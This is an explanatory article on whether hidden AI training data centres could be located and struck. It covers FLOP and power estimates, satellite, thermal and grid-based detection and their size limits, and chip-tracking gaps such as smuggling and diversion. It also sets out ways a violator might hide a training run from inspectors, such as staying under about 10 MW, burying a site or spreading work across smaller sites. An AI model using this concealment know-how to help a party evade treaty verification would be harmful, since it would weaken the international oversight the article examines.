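# Whether Covert AI Training Facilities Could Be Located and Disabled by Force

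## What is a covert training facility, and who would use force against one?

A covert training facility is a site that runs the specialised chips used for advanced AI systems, and whose operator hides its existence or purpose from other states or inspectors. It is uncertain whether any large one exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that large, secret, state-run facilities probably do not exist yet, but that this may change as governments recognise what is at stake in AI.

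Proposals for treaties that limit AI development depend on whether another state could find a covert training facility and, as a last resort, destroy it, because a signatory might cheat. Theories of deterrence between AI powers also depend on this, since a threat to sabotage a rival's project means little if the rival can hide the project.

### What a training run needs

A current AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions or even trillions in the largest systems. These weights determine how the model responds to an input. A training run is the computation that produces or improves the weights using data or practice. With text, the computer feeds the model a batch of passages, measures how badly it predicts each next word, calculates what small adjustment to each weight would have reduced the error, applies the adjustments and moves on to the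 next batch. Training by practice works similarly, except that the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the adjustments favour whatever led to success.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. For language models, engineers estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the training data. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training methods, also uses this rule of thumb. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

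No single chip can do that much computation in a useful time. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second (*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 989.4 trillion). At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 would need roughly 79 years for 10^24 FLOP and 7,900 years for 10^26.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips must pool their results continually, not just at the end. Each chip handles its share of a batch, and then all of them combine their adjustments to the model before the next batch begins. This happens many thousands of times. Running a finished model for users, called inference, requires far less traffic between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a safeguard based on this difference. A group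 of, for example, 128 chips would have fast links to one another, but its outside connection would be too slow for training, though still fast enough to deliver text.

A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that keeps such a cluster running. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks, and the network that connects them is also bulky. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes a reference design for 8,192 chips in which 256 switches connect to another 36. Copper cable between racks works only up to about 3 metres, and the optical cable in the lowest layer of the network reaches roughly 50 metres, so the racks have to stand close together. The site also needs a large, steady supply of electricity, with substations and transformers big enough to handle it. Almost all of that electricity becomes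 heat, which pumps, chillers or cooling towers must remove.

A covert facility also needs people. Teague and colleagues point to Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many of the usual repairs require a technician to do something by hand, such as unplugging an optical connector and plugging it back in, or cleaning dust off a fibre. A secret facility would still have all these requirements, which is the main reason people hope to detect one.

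### How many chips, and how much electricity

The number of chips follows from a division:

chips = total FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the cluster achieves, since memory limits, network delays and software overhead use up the rest. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which uses the same relation in reverse to estimate the size of past training runs, takes 30% as a reasonable baseline. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. At 40% utilisation, each H100 contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The power column below assumes about 1.3 kW per chip, including all equipment.

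| Size of training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 145,000 | 190 MW |

Sources differ on the power per chip. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network, or 1.5 kW per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 1 kW, which would bring the three runs down to 0.3, 29 and 145 MW. This difference is small compared with the factor of 500 between the smallest and largest runs. The paper also estimates that 100 such chips fit in a 12-metre container, so three containers would hold the cluster for 10^24 FLOP, while the cluster for 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be a large industrial installation.

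The 100-day duration is also an assumption, and the operator controls it. Over a full year, 10^26 FLOP takes only about 7,900 chips and 10 MW. A slower project can therefore be smaller, but there are more months in which somebody might find it.

Few of the largest sites use only H100s, so analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses satellite images and permits to estimate the size of AI data centres, estimates that Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI campus in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of computing equipment. On the table's assumptions, that campus could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. Epoch AI adds 20–50% for cooling and other overhead, which brings the total to 1.0–1.3 kW per H100-equivalent. The table's power figures are therefore about right for a modern site,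 if a little high.

### Three different targets

Talk of bombing data centres tends to run together three situations that have little in common from an attacker's point of view.

Colossus 2 is a known commercial campus, as are most of the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers, whose computing equipment has a combined capacity of 15.1 GW. An attacker would not need to search for these known sites, but would still face air defences, legal constraints and the risk of retaliation. States have apparently attacked such places already. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that, according to analysts, both the United States and Iran had attacked data centres in the Persian Gulf region. The reported attacks help show how exposed a known commercial building is, but not whether anyone could find a hidden one.

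At a known site with a hidden purpose, outsiders know the address and perhaps the number of chips, but not what the chips are computing. An operator could declare a data centre for inference and use it for a forbidden training run, or hide undeclared chips in a walled-off room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes building checks, similar to the security cameras that data centres already use, to rule out such rooms. Scher and Thiergart treat the use of known chips as a separate problem from locating chips. The tools for it include inspectors, registers of what each chip did, and a partial re-run of the declared work to check it against the record.

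There is little reason to use force against a facility that inspectors already monitor, since Koopmanschap and Barten observe that its chips are concentrated behind a single point where the operator can cut the power. Other states might consider force if the host state expels the inspectors or never admits them. The attacker then knows the site's location but not whether anything there justifies an attack.

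A site nobody outside the project knows of is harder still, because the attacker knows neither where it is nor what it is for. Teague and colleagues call such undeclared capacity "dark compute." It could be underground, in a building that passes for a factory, or on the seabed, although Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is comparatively unlikely after working through the case of an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site disguised as a factory belongs in this group even though satellites photograph its roof, because it looks like one of many industrial buildings until someone has a reason to suspect it.

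A covert facility is one whose purpose or existence is hidden, unlike an openly built campus. Much of the confidence that force would work seems to come from picturing open campuses, which are enormous and have published addresses. But companies build in the open because nothing forbids these sites. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as no agreement restricts them. Once an agreement does, they expect violators to turn to covert methods, such as spreading a run across many smaller sites. The sites an enforcer most needed to reach under a ban would therefore be missing from today's catalogues.

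### Who has raised the use of force

Under a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but states could escalate to other means of disrupting a project.

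Deterrence theorists are more explicit about weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states already restrain one another through the threat of sabotage, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The means they list range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

In August 2026 the idea reached mainstream US policy analysis. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, recommends that US policymakers use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. The passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* places missiles and bombs last among the options and calls them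 the most dangerous, although that headline and other press coverage made the recommendation sound like a call for military action.

### Four steps that must all succeed

To stop a covert project by force, an attacker has to find the site, be sure what it is, disable it, and keep the project from recovering.

Searchers need to find the site before the training run ends, because once it ends the operator can copy the weights file and move it. A run may last only 100 days. Construction takes longer and gives searchers more time, unless the operator already has a suitable building and a stock of chips.

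Finding a suspected site would not confirm that it is a covert training facility, because a large building with a heavy, steady electrical load might equally be an ordinary data centre or a cryptocurrency mine. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence it would need before taking increasingly aggressive measures. The standard of proof would presumably have to be high, because a mistake would mean an unprovoked attack on another country's civilian industry.

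A data centre cannot compute for long without electricity or cooling, so an attacker could disable one without levelling it. But the project might recover afterwards. Large training runs often stop and restart (Meta had 419 interruptions), so operators save copies of the partly trained weights and resume from the latest one. If a copy is stored elsewhere, and enough chips survive or the operator can replace them, a strike delays the project and costs it money but does not end it.

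The probabilities of the four steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole sequence would then work about 41% of the time. At 90% a step, it would still work only about 66% of the time. A well-prepared opponent may also lower the odds of several steps at once. For example, putting a facility deep inside a mountain makes it hard both to see and to damage.

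How bad those odds are depends on whether force is meant to deter a secret project or to prevent one. The threat could deter even with mediocre odds, because a government considering a secret project might well drop it if it faced a 41% chance of losing billions of dollars of hardware and entering an armed conflict. Prevention requires much better odds. Scher and colleagues hold that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and a method that fails one time in three does not meet that standard.

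Published work covers the four steps unevenly. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and do not specify a response, and Scher and Thiergart also set enforcement aside. The questions that follow take the steps roughly in order. They start with physical traces, missing chips and how long a search would take, then turn to what a strike does to a data centre and whether burial or dispersal would defeat a strike. The last questions are about whether the result could last, given falling compute requirements and the power of the states involved.

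## Can buildings, cooling, heat or power use give a facility away?

A large AI data centre will very probably be detectable if its operator doesn't try to hide it. Building one usually takes more than a year, the cooling machinery tends to stand outdoors in long rows, and the site draws as much electricity as a town. Satellites can photograph most of this without anybody's permission. The signs are weaker if a facility is smaller or actively concealed. Below roughly 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, a data centre starts to resemble an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

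### Construction and footprint

Ordinary satellite cameras photograph the ground in reflected sunlight, and clouds or smoke can block their view. The detail an analyst can see depends on the resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, recognising the parts of a data centre takes a resolution of 50 centimetres or better.

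Construction is the easiest stage to notice, because clearing land, pouring foundations and putting on a roof change a wide area over many months. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are detailed enough to show these changes, even though each pixel covers 10 metres. The federation's report uses them, along with sharper images, to follow the construction of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows two construction yards there, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations.

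Ajman shows how well satellites can check a claim about a known place. A searcher would have learned very little from the May 2024 image alone, because a fenced yard with some storage units could be the start of almost anything.

A data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, but once the building is complete, little changes outside except the cars in the car park. The finished building looks like a warehouse, a large box with a pale, flat roof, but generators and cooling machinery around the edge, instead of trucks and loading bays, suggest a data centre.

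### Cooling equipment

The cooling machinery at a large site is hard to miss. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools the fluid circulating through the building. Some chillers shed heat by blowing outdoor air over a hot coil, so they have to stand outside, where they look like long boxes with a grid of small fans on top. Others sit indoors and pass their heat to cooling towers, which have much larger fans, often several feet across. The small fans on a chiller can be told apart only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimetres.

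Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate how much power a site can draw. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its researchers first identify the type of cooling, then count the units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those features into the cooling capacity of each unit. Two formulas do the rest:

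IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lights also give off. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to that of the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

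One building at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 212 MW at the standard rates of 3 gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton and 4.396 kW per ton.

Few estimates will be that close. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be double or half what the model predicts. Epoch AI's predictions are between 77% and 118% of the other figures it has for comparison, but the researchers tuned the model on those figures, so this is not an independent test. They think an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An analyst can also misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers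 for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 GW, which is implausible for a building of that size.

Estimating computing capacity from power also requires guessing the type of chip, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kW each. Its projection for the third quarter of 2028 is 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.44 kW each. Power would grow by a factor of 1.7 and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the owner's known purchases and the building's opening date, which would not work if the owner were unknown.

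A big AI site can lack visible cooling equipment, the most useful visual sign, even when nobody has tried to hide the facility. The standard Amazon Web Services data hall has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

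### How Epoch AI finds sites, and how many it has found

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news stories, social media posts, other databases and its own earlier research, and rarely starts by scanning the landscape. If it knows only a city or county, its researchers look through images of the area by hand. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find nearby sites by accident, as when a search for one of Meta's buildings in New Albany, Ohio, turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

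The researchers tell a data centre from a factory or warehouse by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits then provide much of the detail. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit, which often lists the number of generators and the capacity of each.

Public mapping of AI facilities has expanded quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI data that located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also gives 15%, but as a share of AI compute in November 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that its map covers 45% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

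The other 55% is not necessarily hidden, because the map prioritises the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and still consists mainly of data centres in the United States. Epoch AI notes that many data centres under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. The 45% is also not the probability of finding a covert facility, because nearly every search began with a public lead, and a covert project would not announce itself or, presumably, publish its permits.

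### Heat seen in infrared

A thermal infrared sensor measures the radiation that surfaces emit because they are warm. A site's thermal signature is the heat it gives off, as such a sensor records it. The raw measurement converts to a temperature only on the assumption that the surface is a perfect emitter, and real materials emit somewhat less. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) gives the relation as

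apparent temperature = ε^(1/4) × true temperature

with both temperatures in kelvin. The emissivity, ε, is 1 for a perfect emitter and lower for everything else. A roof at 300 K (27 °C) appears about 4 degrees too cool if its emissivity is 0.95, and about 8 degrees too cool if it is 0.90. Two neighbouring roofs at the same temperature can therefore differ by 4 degrees in the image because of their materials alone. Analysts can correct for this if they know what the roofs are made of.

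Public thermal satellites are also too coarse to pick out most buildings. ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, has a resolution of 70 metres and observes each place every three to five days, at varying times of day. Landsat, an American Earth-observation programme, takes a thermal image of each place every 16 days at 100 metres per pixel, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating city temperatures. The European Space Agency says the resolution of surface-temperature products ranges from 100 metres for Landsat 8 to several kilometres for instruments such as the one on Sentinel-3.

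A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on roughly 2,000 square metres. It would fill at most a fifth of a Landsat thermal pixel, which covers 10,000 square metres, and two-fifths of an ECOSTRESS pixel, which covers 4,900. If the whole facility were 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings, the Landsat pixel would warm by about 2 degrees and the ECOSTRESS pixel by about 4. A different roofing material could produce the same change.

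A facility of this kind gives off plenty of heat. Ten megawatts from 2,000 square metres is 5 kW per square metre, about five times the strength of full sunlight. But most of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, and these satellites measure surfaces. Pulse 2.0's *Data Centers Can Raise Nearby Temperatures By Up To 4 Degrees* describes an Arizona State University study which found that the air leaving data centre condensers was 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) hotter than the surrounding atmosphere. The researchers measured this by driving around Phoenix with temperature sensors on their vehicles, and a foreign intelligence service could not count on having that kind of access.

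Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper covering more than 6,000 data centres, which found that land temperatures around them had risen by about 2 °C on average, and by 9 °C in extreme cases. The paper had not been peer reviewed. According to Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C*, the effect extended 10 kilometres from the sites and was only 30% weaker at 7 kilometres. Chris Preist of the University of Bristol cautioned that sunlight on the buildings might account for part of the warming. Even if the finding holds up, warming spread over such a wide area would do little to identify a particular building. The researchers also knew where the data centres were and when they had opened, which a searcher would still be trying to find out.

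Scher and Thiergart suggest a more specific sign. Since the chips run constantly and the cooling matches their heat output, a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day while other buildings warm and cool. Testing for this requires repeated images at different hours. Over a 100-day training run, Landsat would provide about six images and ECOSTRESS between 20 and 33, but cloudy days would reduce the number of usable ones.

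Commercial thermal satellites are much sharper. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the imagery company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, at which the same 2,000-square-metre building would cover about 160 pixels. The federation expects such images to show useful detail but leaves testing this to future research. Most of the public evidence so far comes from SatVu itself. SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, with visible heat from the cooling systems and substations. The image shows how sharp the sensor is, but the site is a bitcoin mine, so it also shows how closely a mine can resemble an AI data centre. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company can spot a data centre starting up days or weeks before the operator announces it. That is plausible, but the company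 must already know where the site is.

Drones and aircraft can get closer still. In March 2026 the analytics firm SynMax (2026) flew a drone with a thermal camera over a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, to check whether it had started operating. But a hostile government can refuse access to its airspace, and would have the most reason to do so if it were running a forbidden project.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres, because AI chips produce so much heat. The resolution of public satellites is still too coarse to find a 10 MW site this way. Thermal images look more useful for checking whether a suspected data centre is running.

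### Substations and power lines

Nearly all large data centres connect to the grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming supply. In the United States, a substation usually looks like a grey lot with metal frames and box-shaped transformers, and it shows up in the same half-metre images as the buildings. In China, it is often inside a rectangular building with only the cables visible. Operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put it indoors.

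An analyst can sometimes estimate a data centre's power supply from its substations alone. At xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third was about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's announcements supported this. That gives a total of about 308 MW, close to the published figure of 300 MW. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with that total but much less precise.

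Colossus also shows that the equipment a facility uses to generate its own electricity can be visible from above. In April 2025 an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had permits for only 15. Turbines have tall exhaust stacks and stand in rows, so they are fairly easy to count from above. The photograph came from a flight commissioned for this purpose, but satellite images could also have shown how many there were.

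Analysts could also follow transmission lines to their ends and look at what is there, since a 100 MW load has to get its electricity from somewhere. Development Seed, which mapped electricity grids for the World Bank, found that high-voltage towers become recognisable at about half a metre per pixel. It had to process tens of millions of images for each country, which a state could manage. But transmission lines lead to steelworks and chemical plants too, and a substation next to a suspicious building may supply something else.

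### Round-the-clock electricity demand

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity during the day than at night. A data centre runs continuously, so its consumption stays high and fairly flat. Seeing this pattern requires a utility's meter records. A treaty inspector might get them, but an adversary's utilities are unlikely to hand them over, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the records.

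Data centres' power demand is less steady than people often assume. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres on its map typically use an average of 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Many other electricity customers have a similar profile. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, telephone exchanges, cold-storage warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, enough to power a cluster of about 75,000 H100s, and some reach 500 MW.

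Ordinary data centres add many more candidates. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were larger than 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 were larger than 0.1 MW. They thought the first range was probably too low because they lacked data on private company facilities and on China. Construction has boomed since then, so the number of data centres above 10 MW must have risen. As of early 2026, one commercial database lists more than 13,000 data centres, including cryptocurrency sites. Bordelon, of Princeton University's library, describes it as the most comprehensive.

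An investigator with complete utility records who was looking for a 10 MW facility would have to check at least several hundred data centres worldwide, plus mines and factories, which would be laborious but possible. For a 0.1 MW facility, the candidates would include every business with a similar demand for refrigeration or telecommunications, and the United States alone has millions of these.

### What changes as the facility gets smaller

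Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the facility size at which each detection method stops working, which they call its breaking point. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent and an operator who is not hiding anything.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What looks the same | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Long rows of large units, usually with substations and generators nearby | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines | Yes |
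| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of its size | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Doubtful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Standard air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings | No |

Economics explains most of the change between 10,000 and 1,000. Large, ground-mounted cooling towers make financial sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they are normally found at big buildings. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A row of large towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

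OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, uses air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. The argument that cooling equipment gives a site away still mostly holds for a 10 MW site of this type, because it needs about ten chillers. A ton of refrigeration removes about 3.5 kW of heat, so the site needs around 2,800 tons, and each chiller has a capacity of a few hundred tons. A 1 MW site needs only one chiller, which would not stand out on a roof because central chillers serve 19% of US commercial floorspace.

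A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a single container and uses the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but this doesn't help when the outside has no distinctive features.

These limits will also change as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will draw 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent in 2028. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 would draw only about 4.4 MW and might not need cooling towers. Sites are visible because of the power they draw and the heat they have to remove, so the limit is better expressed as 10 MW than as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

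### How good is the evidence for 10 MW?

The figure is based largely on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies satellite images by whether they contain a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it correctly identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The smallest included a university cluster.

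Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size, which makes the 100% detection rate hard to interpret. If the program found 10 out of 10 large sites, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If it found 20 out of 20, the miss rate could be as high as 14%. The misses are just as uncertain, since a program that could spot half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test does not establish where in that range detection begins to fail.

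They also do not report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. In a search of a whole country, such false alarms could matter more than the data centres the program missed. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million ordinary commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge much of this. They say a single study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers. This seems right, but their statement that satellites "reliably" detect facilities above 10 MW is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists is much more sceptical. It considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, warns that even very large ones may look too generic to recognise, and describes automated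 detection as still "primarily conceptual."

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between recognising a data centre and searching for one. Clymer's program judged particular images, and Epoch AI usually begins with a name or a county. Their results show that a person or a program looking at the right place can often recognise a large data centre, but not that anyone could find all the large data centres in a country without leads. The cost of images would not stop a government from trying. At $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of the commercial range, one full set for a country of a million square kilometres would cost $15 million. The hard part would be ruling out all the buildings mistaken for data centres.

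This is one reason proposals for verification rarely rely on satellites alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining images, including infrared ones, with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency set a precedent in nuclear verification, where it uses satellite imagery to check states' declarations and plan inspections. Visual signs and power records also complement each other, because a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual electricity bill.

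The importance of the 10 MW limit depends on what an agreement forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their strict limits on training runs between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 290,000 chips and 380 MW, which would be very hard to overlook. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 chips and 3.8 MW, just below the range in which anyone has shown that satellites can detect a facility. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size needs only about 0.4 MW. Someone could exceed that limit in a building with nothing unusual on its roof, but going far beyond it would require more chips or more time.

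## Can missing chips reveal a hidden facility?

Missing chips can suggest that a hidden facility might exist and put a rough limit on its size, but they seldom show where it is. Several authors would nevertheless rather track chips than look for buildings. Scher and Thiergart argue that secret data centres may be hard to find, whereas few companies make AI chips, and the chips are more closely tied to the activity that an agreement would restrict. They also expect distributed training to let developers split one training run across many linked data centres. They would monitor both chips and buildings, but expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

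Koopmanschap and Barten point out that tracking every new chip from the factory would also narrow the search, because inspectors would only need to look for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

### From the factory to the data centre

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia and other designers send their plans to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes almost all advanced processors. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data quickly. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too. Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative with comparable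 scale or yield (the share of chips that work).

They think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If tracking failed, states could in principle halt production at the handful of known plants.

A chipmaker can count its chips correctly and still be wrong about who is buying them. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

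The records get worse after the chips leave the factory. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. A policy researcher told AI Frontiers, for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that the bureau require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner.

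Investigators can notice a gap between the number of chips a company imports and the number found at its sites, as happened with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s because most were newer and faster models. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 26 days.

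Nobody has proved where those chips went. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China, and Megaspeed says it follows export-control law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The investigators had an importer's name and two totals to compare, but they could not work out from the difference where to look next.

### How many chips are unaccounted for?

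Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same subtraction to the whole world, using Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips.

| Group | Chips (millions) |
|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown owners | 3.36 |
| Total | about 20.2 |

The paper's "chips" may be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

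About 4.5 million chips are not in the first row. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace many of these too, which would leave "on the order of a million" with no identifiable owner. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since a cluster can't contain more chips than are missing. The million is a judgement about how many chips would remain untraced, not a calculation, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

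The bound also assumes that the chips with known owners are where they should be. Epoch AI traced 78% of the chips to a company, but its map of data centres covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, so much of the stock has a known owner but no published location. If a government requisitioned chips from one of its own companies, or a company moved them to an undeclared building, they would still be counted as chips with known owners. The number of unaccounted-for chips therefore limits what an outsider could assemble by smuggling, but not what a state could do with the chips its companies already own.

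A limit of a million H100-equivalents is not very useful for a single site, because a cluster that large would be about as big as Colossus 2. Satellite images would probably reveal it long before chip accounting ruled it out. Chip accounting matters more for smaller projects, where it would have to be extremely accurate. The next table assumes a 100-day run at 40% utilisation, as before, and a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

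| Size of training run | H100s needed | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 290 | 0.0014% |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 2,900 | 0.014% |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 | 0.14% |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 290,000 | 1.4% |

A million unaccounted chips is about 5% of the stock. To rule out a hidden 10^26 FLOP training run by counting chips, investigators would have to shrink that gap to about one thirty-fifth of its size. For a 10^24 FLOP run, they would have to account for all but a truckload, at most, of the world's chips. Broken and scrapped chips alone might exceed that allowance.

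### What is known about smuggling into China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The resulting black market is the best available evidence on how many chips can disappear.

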